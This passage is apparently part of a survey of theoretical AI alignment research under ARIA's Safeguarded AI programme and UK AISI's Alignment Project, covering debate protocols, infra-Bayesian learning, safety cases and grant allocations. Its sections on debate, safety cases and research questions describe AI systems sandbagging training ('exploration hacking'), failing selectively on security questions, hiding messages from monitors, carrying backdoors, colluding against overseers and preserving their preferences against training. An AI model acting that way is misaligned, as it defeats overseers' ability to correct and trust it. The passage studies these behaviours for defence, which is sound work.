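If the umbrella choice is repeated for 100 days, V* is 0.5, so the benchmark is 50. If the adversary makes it rain on 60% of days, an agent that never takes the umbrella has an expected total of 40, so its regret is 10. A good learner's regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, T. With 100 times as many rounds, total regret is ten times as large, so average regret per round falls to a tenth.

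An agent that always expects the worst could be too timid to be useful, so Appel and Kosoy require it to have low regret for every hypothesis on its list that happens to be true. If the chance of rain is really 0.2 every day, for example, carrying an umbrella wastes 0.3 a day. Suppose the list also includes the narrower hypothesis that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.3. Under that hypothesis, going without is worth at least 0.7, so the agent has to learn to leave the umbrella at home. It stays pessimistic only where its hypotheses don't narrow the possibilities. The agent therefore needs a good list, because if its only hypothesis is that anything might happen, it will always carry the umbrella.

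There is also a technical reason to measure regret against the worst case. For some problems of this kind, regret measured against a more common benchmark, the best action in hindsight, must grow exponentially with the length of the task.

Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower limits on regret for a very general version of the game. The limits don't meet, but they are close enough to determine which lists of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows like the square root of T, or any other power of T below T. But the algorithm used to prove the upper limit isn't computationally efficient, which is a serious drawback for a theory about agents with limited computing power.

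Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case in which the actions and outcomes are points inside balls and the rewards and constraints are linear. The simpler of their algorithms keeps a set of average outcomes that the adversary seems able to produce. It picks the action with the best worst case in that set, repeats the action many times, and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the set, the algorithm enlarges the set to include it. Since the set starts out too small, the agent's expectations are optimistic at first, and it lowers them only after results are worse than the set allowed. The agent may never learn everything the adversary could do, but possibilities the adversary never uses don't reduce its reward.

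They also showed that several small extensions of this case are NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm exists for them if the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, as nearly all computer scientists believe. To learn quickly in this way, an agent will need hypotheses with a special structure.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem, without probabilities, in which a hypothesis only separates what can happen from what can't. For example, the laws of physics and a car's design limit where the car can be a second from now, but they don't determine what the driver will do. The learner predicts a set of possible positions. It makes an overconfident mistake if the car ends up outside the set, and an underconfident one if the set includes positions that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proved that, over N predictions, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee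 either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly with the square root of N, or grows in proportion to N. The square-root case doesn't occur in the classical theory, where every hypothesis gives a single answer.

This is very close to the mathematics Dalrymple wanted for world models, and a grid operator is in much the same position as someone predicting the car. That overlap probably explains why a programme about verification included agent theory.

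Kosoy and Pathak did this work because they see alignment as, at its core, a learning problem. An AI system acting for its user has only partial information about what the user wants, and it must also learn about a world that includes other agents, some perhaps more powerful than itself. If so, alignment needs learners that don't assume they have an exact model of their surroundings. But working out what a person wants is much harder than a repeated choice with linear rewards, and they call their result a small step.

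It isn't clear how much of this work ARIA paid for. The two papers from 2025 appeared during the first phase, and Kosoy and Pathak's came out in October 2026, after ARIA had marked the project as closed. Some other papers explicitly acknowledge the programme's support, such as *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026), which isn't about agents as such. Others have also worked on infra-Bayesianism, including in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

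### Simulated worlds for testing agents

Fernando Rosas of the University of Sussex leads a project on world models that uses computational mechanics, the study of how much of a process's past is needed to predict its future. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) apply this to safety testing. Developers could put an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it, like the philosophers' brain in a vat, but an accurate simulation may need so much computing power that they can run only a few narrow tests. Rosas and his colleagues examine how far developers can simplify the simulation without making assumptions about the agent inside it.

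A model can save memory by merging situations that lead to the same future. Suppose a simulated power station can shut down because of a storm or because the agent overloaded it, and the possible futures are the same in both cases. A model that merges the two cases would store only that the station is down. It would still respond correctly to anything the agent did next, but an investigator examining the model's state couldn't tell whether the agent had caused the shutdown.

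Rosas and colleagues found a general trade-off between efficiency and interpretability in world models, and that no single model is best for every purpose. They give procedures for building models that use as little memory as possible, for building models that let people trace bad outcomes to their causes, and for finding the limit of what can be learned.

The paper is relevant to anyone who tests agents. It leaves the agent unspecified, which is useful because the tester may not know how the agent works. However, it is adjacent theory because its results are about the simulated world.

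### Proofs about connected systems

David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK and the independent researcher Matteo Capucci lead two closely related projects on systems made of interacting parts. Myers works with double categories, which have two kinds of arrow between their objects instead of the usual one and so can describe two kinds of relationship at once. In his systems theory, one kind of arrow wires systems together and the other compares them, for example by matching a detailed model of a regional power grid with a coarse one. The rules of the double category ensure that if every region has a sound coarse model, wiring those models together gives a sound model of the country. Capucci's project is about the languages people use to specify what such systems should do.

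Capucci and Myers worked together on certificates in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026). A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling until a system settles down, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Finding one proves that the system is stable. But connecting two stable systems can produce an unstable one.

For example, suppose two regional grids each halve any disturbance every minute, so each is stable on its own. Once they are connected, each also picks up a fraction of its neighbour's disturbance every minute. If both start with a disturbance of 1 and the fraction is 0.6, a minute later both have 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the disturbance keeps growing. If the fraction is 0.25, both have 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the disturbance dies away.

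Assume-guarantee reasoning lets the engineers in each region handle this without a model of the whole network. With a fraction of 0.25, the first team proves that if the disturbances in its own region and the neighbouring one are both at most 1, its own will still be at most 1 a minute later. The second team proves the same about its region. Each proof guarantees what the other assumes, so if both regions start within the limit, they stay within it. With a fraction of 0.6, neither team can complete its proof, which is the right result. If Lyapunov functions can be combined in this way, engineers who replace a transformer would have to redo only that region's proof.

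None of this requires the systems to have goals. The proof would look the same if one grid had an AI controller and the other a mechanical one. Myers's project counts as adjacent theory because an agent theorist could use it to describe how an agent fits into its surroundings. Capucci's counts as other theory because its stated subject is specification, but the two projects are so similar that the difference in category shouldn't matter much.

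Abate's project, SAINT ("Safe AI ageNTs"), aims to certify AI agents "in the world". The University of Oxford describes its method as neural synthesis, which builds on an established field that finds certificates for the behaviour of autonomous AI systems. Ammann's 2026 thesis cites an older paper by Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and two colleagues on Lyapunov functions in the form of neural networks. Such a certificate concerns what the system does, and its proof doesn't depend on whether the system wants anything, so the project is other theory despite the word "agents" in its title.

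### The change of plan

ARIA planned to give the largest single award in the original programme, £18 million for machine learning, to one non-profit organisation. The organisation would train the assistants, proof-searchers and controllers required for the gatekeeper plan. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and its call for the main award is dated June 2025.

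Dalrymple stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, he says that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon be able to do most of what he wanted the new organisation to build. He told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. Dalrymple decided to spend more on the mathematical toolkit, which any company's models could then use.

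ARIA then also cancelled a planned second round of application projects, on physical systems such as power grids. The round was meant partly to show that there was a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved wrong. The first-round projects were to run to their scheduled end, including one on the supply of medicines whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

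In spring 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director. Dalrymple had served almost three years, the normal term for an ARIA director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as an intended feature of the agency, whose directors have a limited time to abandon what isn't working. The theorists' and toolmakers' existing contracts, funding and objectives didn't change.

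In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI was progressing quickly, and countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. Without that agreement, a working gatekeeper might still have been useful, but anyone could have released AI without one. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with its software.

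Formal proof is more promising in cybersecurity than in most of the physical world. In its call of 20 May, ARIA limits its claims to attacks that consist of sending data to a computer, excluding those that trick employees or tamper with suppliers. It cites estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. People designed the computer and wrote its code, so in principle they can describe everything it might do. This avoids much, but not all, of the criticism that a model may not match the world. Manufacturers often describe a processor's behaviour only in long prose documents, whose ambiguities become apparent when two designs behave differently.

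The traditional obstacle to formal verification is labour. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA thinks AI can now do much of this work. It cites a test in which ordinary language models produced verified programs from formal specifications in 82% of tasks in one programming language, but only 27% in another. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify something, a week for a separate team to attack it, and a week to choose the next target.

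ARIA offered £20 million in total through the call, with about £2.5–3.5 million for each team that builds software. One team could therefore receive as much as ARIA had set aside for all its theorists in their first year. ARIA has since chosen eight projects costing £22 million in total, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in Android devices. In September 2026 ARIA reopened the call on a rolling basis, with 31 October as the first deadline.

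It is uncertain how much the theorists gained from the cancelled £18 million. According to Ammann's thesis, ARIA moved it to the tooling side of the programme, which covers theory, software, interfaces and social questions. But the sums ARIA had offered for those four areas, plus the £22 million for cybersecurity, come to about £45 million. Adding the £18 million would bring the total to about £63 million, which is more than the programme's budget. Unless ARIA found more money, it must have spent less than it announced on at least one of these items. By May 2026 it had committed all the tooling money, so new theorists are unlikely to join before the programme ends in late 2027.

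### What happened to the theory

On paper, Ammann's plan keeps most of the mathematical aims. She still wants one framework in which people can combine different kinds of model, attach specifications and certificates, and track changes, and she still plans a reference definition of the languages. Her version is more ambitious in some respects. Many verification tools assume that a system has finitely many states, or that a finite list of numbers describes each state. She wants to drop both assumptions and require only that the states form a σ-compact space, one that a sequence of compact pieces can cover, as longer and longer intervals cover the number line.

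The programme has dropped the largest goal of the original theory call. Dalrymple had hoped eventually to combine models of every process critical to humanity's survival. A worldwide network of safeguarding AI systems would have used the combined model to prevent any AI, including the network's own members, from taking catastrophic action. Ammann's thesis includes no such network. She expects the most important uses to come from other people building on the open-source tools after ARIA has finished.

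Work on the mathematics of uncertainty continued but lost its most immediate use, in controllers for physical systems. Ordinary software verification doesn't need probabilities to deal with attackers, whose moves are even less predictable than component failures, because it proves that a property holds for every possible input. Work on credal sets will matter more if the programme reaches the later applications on Ammann's list, such as epidemics, climate and the economy. The programme is due to end in 2027, so most of those applications may have to wait for another funder.

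The new plan also drops two of the original precautions, which were to train the AI that searches for proofs narrowly and to limit the assistants that write world models to human-level ability. A company's general-purpose model comes with neither restriction. The checker will still reject bad proofs, but it can't detect whether a specification leaves out something people care about.

Ammann wants new interfaces that draw people's attention to hidden assumptions and surprising cases in a specification. She leaves open how much AI can help, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are. She also asks whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, the checker will still work, but people will have to write and review specifications with much less help.

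## The theoretical questions in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds work on two challenges, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The first, which researchers call AI control, is to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even when they try to. The second is to design AI systems that don't try to endanger it.

AISI divided its agenda by discipline, so that an economist can turn straight to the questions for economists, whereas ARIA wanted many kinds of mathematician to build one language together. The areas run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Some lists of questions are much longer than others, but AISI warns that this mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators have worked on so far. It also welcomes projects that address the two challenges in ways the agenda doesn't mention. AISI says in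 *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates.

Five of the areas are mainly theoretical: complexity theory, learning theory, economic and game theory, information theory and cryptography, and probabilistic methods. Debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, appears in most of them. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate in 2018 with two colleagues at OpenAI, later worked at AISI.

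### Why a weak judge might be enough

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't check. Two systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to hear enough to settle the point on which the debaters still disagree, not everything about both places.

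The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this holds for human judges has to be tested by experiment, but Irving and colleagues proved a mathematical version using complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If one AI system proposes a solution and this judge checks it, they can solve the problems in NP, the class whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. If two systems debate over a polynomial number of turns, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

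Suppose the question is how many primes are below 1,024. Alice says 173, and Bob knows the answer is 172. Alice has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, so Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice splits it in the same way. After ten rounds the range contains a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob could not have won. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the debate would take a thousand rounds. A program could still judge it, although no computer could ever examine all those numbers.

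No computer could supply Bob's answers either, because he has to know the correct count for every range. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. They worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. Training might also cycle, because once both systems are honest, they could lose the ability to expose lies, and lying would become a winning strategy again. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose the pixels.

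### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power. In its protocols, an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a real mistake by redoing the work, and if there is none, any step he names will pass. The number of human judgements therefore stays the same however long the argument is.

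The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions even though nobody can write down how it works. Complexity theorists already knew how a weak checker can verify the claims of a single powerful prover, but their best-known results fail when the computation consults an oracle. Having two debaters compete overcomes this problem. The second debater may not always be necessary, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle.

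People don't always agree, so a more realistic version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would call its method flawed. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks human raters whether the method is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three-quarters.

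Small errors in such estimates can add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this danger with a number, K. If every human judgement shifts by a small probability, the final answer may shift by up to K times as much. Suppose a conclusion requires people to accept each of 100 steps. If their chance of accepting a step falls from 100% to 99%, the chance that the conclusion survives falls to about 37%. A shift of 0.01 in each judgement shifts the answer by 0.63, so K is at least 63. The number of judgements the protocol needs grows with the square of K, so asking people about all 100 steps would take fewer judgements. The protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. Even when K is 1, the published protocol needs roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. That figure comes from constants chosen for a proof, and a practical version might need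 far fewer.

The more serious restriction is that Alice must write out an argument that people could, in principle, check from beginning to end. For a large computer program, she would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. The 2018 game was attractive because the debaters avoided this by examining only the part in dispute.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

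Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 sub-claims. The claim holds only if all of them are true, and exactly one is false. If Bob knows which one, he points the judge to it and wins. If neither debater knows, Bob has to pick one at random, and he finds the error 1 time in 100. If Alice can break each sub-claim into 100 more, and each of those into another 100, his chance falls to 1 in a million. Bob may be certain that Alice is wrong and still lose nearly every debate, so training would reward Alice for arguing this way.

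Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To identify a false claim, Bob would have to factor the number, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this being infeasible.

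### Estimating instead of refuting

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each sub-claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low.

In the example with 100 sub-claims, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each sub-claim then has a 99% chance of being true, while the main claim has no chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a sub-claim and says that Bob's estimate is too low. If the judge finds the sub-claim true, she gains the size of Bob's error, 0.01. If the judge finds it false, she loses 0.99. She wins 99 times in 100, so her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, and hiding the error no longer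 gives an advantage.

In longer debates, Alice breaks down the sub-claim she picked, and Bob estimates the new parts. Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts how his new estimates conflict with his old one. People judge only the last round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, based on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

However, Bob can use the same estimates against a true argument. If all 100 sub-claims are true and Bob says that one is false, Alice can prove him wrong, but she gains only 0.01. To guarantee that honesty is well rewarded, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, even if the errors combine in the worst possible way. For the 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of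 error in each one can produce a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

Arguments with many independent pieces of evidence are more robust to error. Suppose 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies favour it. Fifteen of the 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

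The main theorem has two halves. If Alice knows a stable way to break down the problem and can answer all the sub-questions, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, where d is the number of levels in the debate. And whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her to

average payoff ≤ (share of her answers that are correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error term that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. If ρ is 4 and there are two levels, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/64, and an Alice who is right only half the time can earn at most 1/128 + η. Developers could therefore read from Alice's payoff whether training had worked. Stability matters only for the first half. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but it doesn't start rewarding false ones. Mathematical proofs are often unstable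 in this sense, and the paper suggests having a computer check those separately.

In the theorem, the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. With 100 sub-claims at once, this factor is 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With three at a time it is only 512, but covering 100 sub-claims then takes five levels, and every extra level shrinks Alice's reward for honesty. The proof also builds Bob with a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs to know the true answers. The theorem therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would find him. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes the open problem of proving that any procedure for building such a Bob must take exponential time, or finding natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time one exists.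 An efficient procedure would bring the theorem much closer to a usable training method.

The first version of the theorem was also wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper of July 2026 lists them as authors. AISI had used the old definition in its agenda and asked there whether it was the right one. Grants from Coefficient Giving and an NSF-funded institute supported two of the three researchers.

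Experiments lag behind the theory. Most tests with language models have used something close to the 2018 game. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that researchers have struggled to show benefits from debates longer than two turns.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. The theorem about prover-estimator debate could supply one part of it, an asymptotic guarantee that a system trained with enough resources would answer correctly. According to UK AISI, a developer who relies on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* has to defend four claims:

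- The training game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- Training has in fact taught the systems to play it well.
- The system will behave in much the same way after deployment.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The theorem supports only the first claim, and only if the human judgements are sound. People may be consistently wrong about certain topics, and a dishonest prover could steer debates towards those topics. AISI therefore asks for a protocol in which the estimator can block questions that exploit such errors, even when nobody knows in advance where the errors are.

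The second claim is difficult because a system may influence its own training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a system tries and is rewarded for, so a debater that never points out a type of flaw will never be rewarded for doing so. It may hold back deliberately to keep training from changing it, which AISI calls exploration hacking. The debates might then appear to have converged even though neither system was playing its best, and a theorem about optimal play would not apply to the result.

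To support the third claim, developers can keep training the system on the questions it receives in use. This limits the average number of errors but can't rule out a single disastrous one, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth claim.

Suppose a system answers a million questions, 100 of which concern the security of the developer's computers, and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, or 100 in total. If errors fall at random, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of the security answers is wrong. A system that deliberately failed on those questions could get all 100 wrong and everything else right, with the same error rate. Standard learning theory assumes random errors. AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer matters much, which might work for research advice, but not where one wrong answer could do serious damage.

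In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify deploying a system after building it. AISI is a partial exception, since it writes sketches of safety cases long before anyone could complete them. But its debate sketch is organised around claims about training rather than the ways the system could hurt people.

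### Questions for five disciplines

Complexity theorists could help with cases where no correct answer is available. The debate theorem gives no guarantee in these cases, although a system could still give its honest best guess. AISI wants a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness. It first suggests, roughly, that a debater is honest if no small program that can consult it can tell its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance, meaning the debater isn't hiding any usable knowledge of its own errors. A good definition might allow debates with less computing power and weaker stability requirements.

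UK AISI's *Learning Theory* includes a problem about goals that refer to things the system can't observe. Suppose an AI system manages a lake for people who care about the fish at the bottom, but its sensors measure only the water at the surface. Formally, there is a hidden state s and a true reward R*(s), and the system sees only observations and occasional human ratings. AISI asks when this information is enough to determine R*, and how much of it the system would need. If R* can't be determined exactly, the next best result would be upper and lower bounds tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. With a solution, developers would know when a system can learn what people value and not just how to produce good sensor readings.

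Another problem in the same area concerns traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. For example, a learner can only find the code to a safe by experimenting, but one wrong code destroys the contents. AISI wants an algorithm whose average regret per round falls towards zero even when the world contains traps and none of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Since no learner can avoid every trap without some prior help, a solution would have to specify what help is enough.

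Economists have studied how to reward someone whose options are unknown. Suppose a manager receives 10% of what a business earns. The owner knows of one action he could take, which would earn the business 100 and require effort equivalent to a loss of 4, leaving the manager with 6. He will choose another action only if it leaves him with at least 6, so the business must earn at least 60 on average. The owner therefore keeps at least 54 on average, whatever the manager's other options are. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* cites a 2015 theorem by Carroll that such proportional contracts are optimal in this situation, provided that no available action could severely harm the owner.

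It isn't safe to assume that condition holds for AI. If the manager's pay can't fall below zero, he might prefer a gamble with a 10% chance of earning 700 and a 90% chance of losing 1,000. The gamble pays him 7 on average but is ruinous for the owner. AISI asks for the best arrangement when such actions exist and every safeguard makes the system less useful. Developers could use an answer to decide how to reward a system whose abilities they don't fully know.

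UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* covers how to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to appear in tests. If a model does something harmful once in a billion queries, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but it will happen about once a day in a service that answers a billion queries a day. The problem specifies the input distribution exactly, and researchers may examine the model itself as well as its answers. A good method would also help with systems that misbehave only when they predict they won't be caught.

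The problems for cryptographers concern what a model can hide. A model that can choose between two equally natural wordings in each of 100 sentences can send 100 hidden bits, enough for about 12 characters. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks for upper limits on how much information a text can conceal, and on how much of it would survive if another system paraphrased the text. With such limits, people would know how far to trust a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning.

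A related problem concerns backdoors, which make a model behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. If a model is simple enough to learn quickly from examples, defenders can easily train a clean copy on its ordinary answers and check whether the two disagree about a suspicious input. Large neural networks are probably too complicated for that. AISI asks for a natural class of models that people can defend efficiently but can't learn efficiently. Finding one would show that defending against backdoors doesn't have to involve relearning the whole model.

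### What the agenda asks about agents

The five theoretical areas contain 26 groups of problems. Only one, "Inner Alignment and Agent Foundations", has agents in its title, and it is the last of eight groups under learning theory. It begins with the possibility that training produces a hidden optimiser, a search process inside the network aimed at a goal its developers didn't intend. Evolution similarly favoured people who liked calorie-rich food, which helped them survive, and the preference persists where it does harm. Researchers have already observed internal search in networks in restricted settings. AISI wants to know when such goals appear, how they grow during training and how to detect them.

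The same group contains the agenda's most direct question about agents. AISI asks for a formal language for agents that have limited computing power and must learn how the world works while working out how to act in it. It wants guarantees that still hold when the agent is part of its environment and the environment can change the agent. Existing theories assume unlimited computing power, perfectly observed rewards, or a clear boundary between agent and world. AISI argues that without better foundations, developers have only patches that may fail once a system rewrites its own decision rules.

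Two groups of questions under economics are also agent theory, or close to it. The first is about bounded rationality. Work on debate usually describes a limited reasoner as one with limited computing time, and AISI asks whether other descriptions, perhaps from behavioural economics, would lead to different outcomes. The second is about agents that can read one another's source code, which might help them cooperate or collude against the people monitoring them. Another economic question is about strategic behaviour in training. Training can change an AI system's preferences in response to what it does, so a system that knows this has a reason to act in ways that preserve its current preferences.

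Much of the rest comes from Kosoy's research programme. AISI cites her for the problems about traps and hidden rewards, and cites her infra-Bayesian theory for two more. One is whether infra-Bayesian learners settle into an equilibrium when they keep meeting new opponents. The other is whether the theory could detect two parts of a network that have begun to treat each other as agents. ARIA and AISI have quite different plans, but both turned to this small body of work for mathematics about agents.

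Several standard questions of agent theory are missing from these five areas or barely present. Logical uncertainty, as in the bet on a digit of π, appears in only one question, about which branch of category theory might handle it. The agenda doesn't cover what makes a physical system an agent, or how to tell which goals it has without records of its training. It also doesn't cover how an agent should decide when someone else has accurately predicted its choice, a problem that has divided decision theorists for decades, although the questions about shared source code come close. It includes no problem about corrigibility, the question of how to design an agent that has its own goals but no incentive to stop people from correcting it or switching it off.

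## The sixty projects the Alignment Project chose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the first round on 30 July 2025, the day the government announced the fund, and gave researchers six weeks to apply. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which it planned to sort between 10 and 17 September, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. AISI shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. It had hoped to make its decisions in November, and it announced 60 awards in eight countries in February 2026.

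At most 7.5% of applications succeeded. About one in eight reached the shortlist, and nearly six in ten of those won a grant. AISI therefore rejected most applications on the basis of an expression of interest, and did so within days if it kept to its timetable. That probably favoured ideas a reviewer could grasp quickly, which may have disadvantaged applicants from small or unfamiliar fields.

### From £15 million to £27 million

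The fund began with over £15 million. At the launch, the UK government said that Amazon Web Services was offering up to £5 million in cloud computing credits and that private investors would put venture capital into companies working on alignment. One of the first backers, the Safe AI Fund, is run by a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, according to the forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*. ARIA also joined, and Ammann, then a technical specialist there, hoped the two programmes could work together on mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI.

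By February 2026 the fund had grown by £12 million, to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), nearly half of the increase and a fifth of the total. Renaissance Philanthropy, another new backer, helps administer that grant. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Sympatico Ventures joined at the same time. When AISI and the government announced the awards, they didn't give figures for Microsoft or Anthropic, or say how much of the total came from British taxpayers.

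CIFAR committed $1 million and is paying four Canadian projects $165,000 each for one year, $660,000 in total, with a possible second year. If the $1 million is the whole budget, the remaining $340,000 would fund a second year for only two of the four at the same rate.

Official sources describe the £27 million differently. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from February 2026, called the money "available" and said a second round was due that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The later version fits better with OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which describes the company's grant as paying for more projects in the current round. If the institute did award all the money, a second round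 would have needed new donations.

Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average of £450,000 per project. The true average is lower if the total includes cloud credits or money that AISI held back. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so a typical grant could be far from the average. For example, 25 grants of £1 million and 35 of about £57,000 would also average £450,000.

Multiplying the number of theory projects by the £450,000 average would probably overestimate what theorists received. A mathematician may need little more than time and a doctoral student, while one of the experimental grants pays for five full-time researchers for two years.

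### Eleven projects that can be classified

AISI's announcement links to a full list of awardees, but that list was not available for this count, so the table covers only the 11 projects that AISI or the recipients' institutions have described. AISI describes three. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four Canadian projects, which may be among the 60 or additional to them. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two, and TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describe one each.

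| Project leaders | Subject | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Van Roy | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Adjacent theory |
| Duchi, Van Roy, Johari | Data needed to learn people's honest preferences | Adjacent theory |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | Adjacent theory |
| Smolin, Dworczak | Design of interactions between people and AI | Adjacent theory |
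| Jin | Guarantees for groups of AI agents | Adjacent theory |
| Kong | Whether further training can correct resistant behaviour | Other theory |
| Jiang | Estimating the probability of very rare failures | Other theory |
| LawZero | Building Scientist AI | Mainly practical |
| Silverstein, Ganguli | Making the results of training predictable | Mainly practical |
| Kahn | Simulated physics data for studying how AI learns | Mainly practical |
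| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Geiping | Whether models can tell when someone is testing them | Mainly practical |

Of the 11 projects, none falls under agent theory, five are adjacent to it, two are other theory and four are mainly practical. Ben Van Roy's project on misalignment comes closest to agent theory and was the hardest to place. Yonatan Kahn's was also difficult, because he wants to answer theoretical questions about learning but proposes to produce a way of generating data. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli start from a theory, but most of their project is testing it. Only the title of Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak's project is public ("Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust"), so its placement is partly a guess based on their field, economics.

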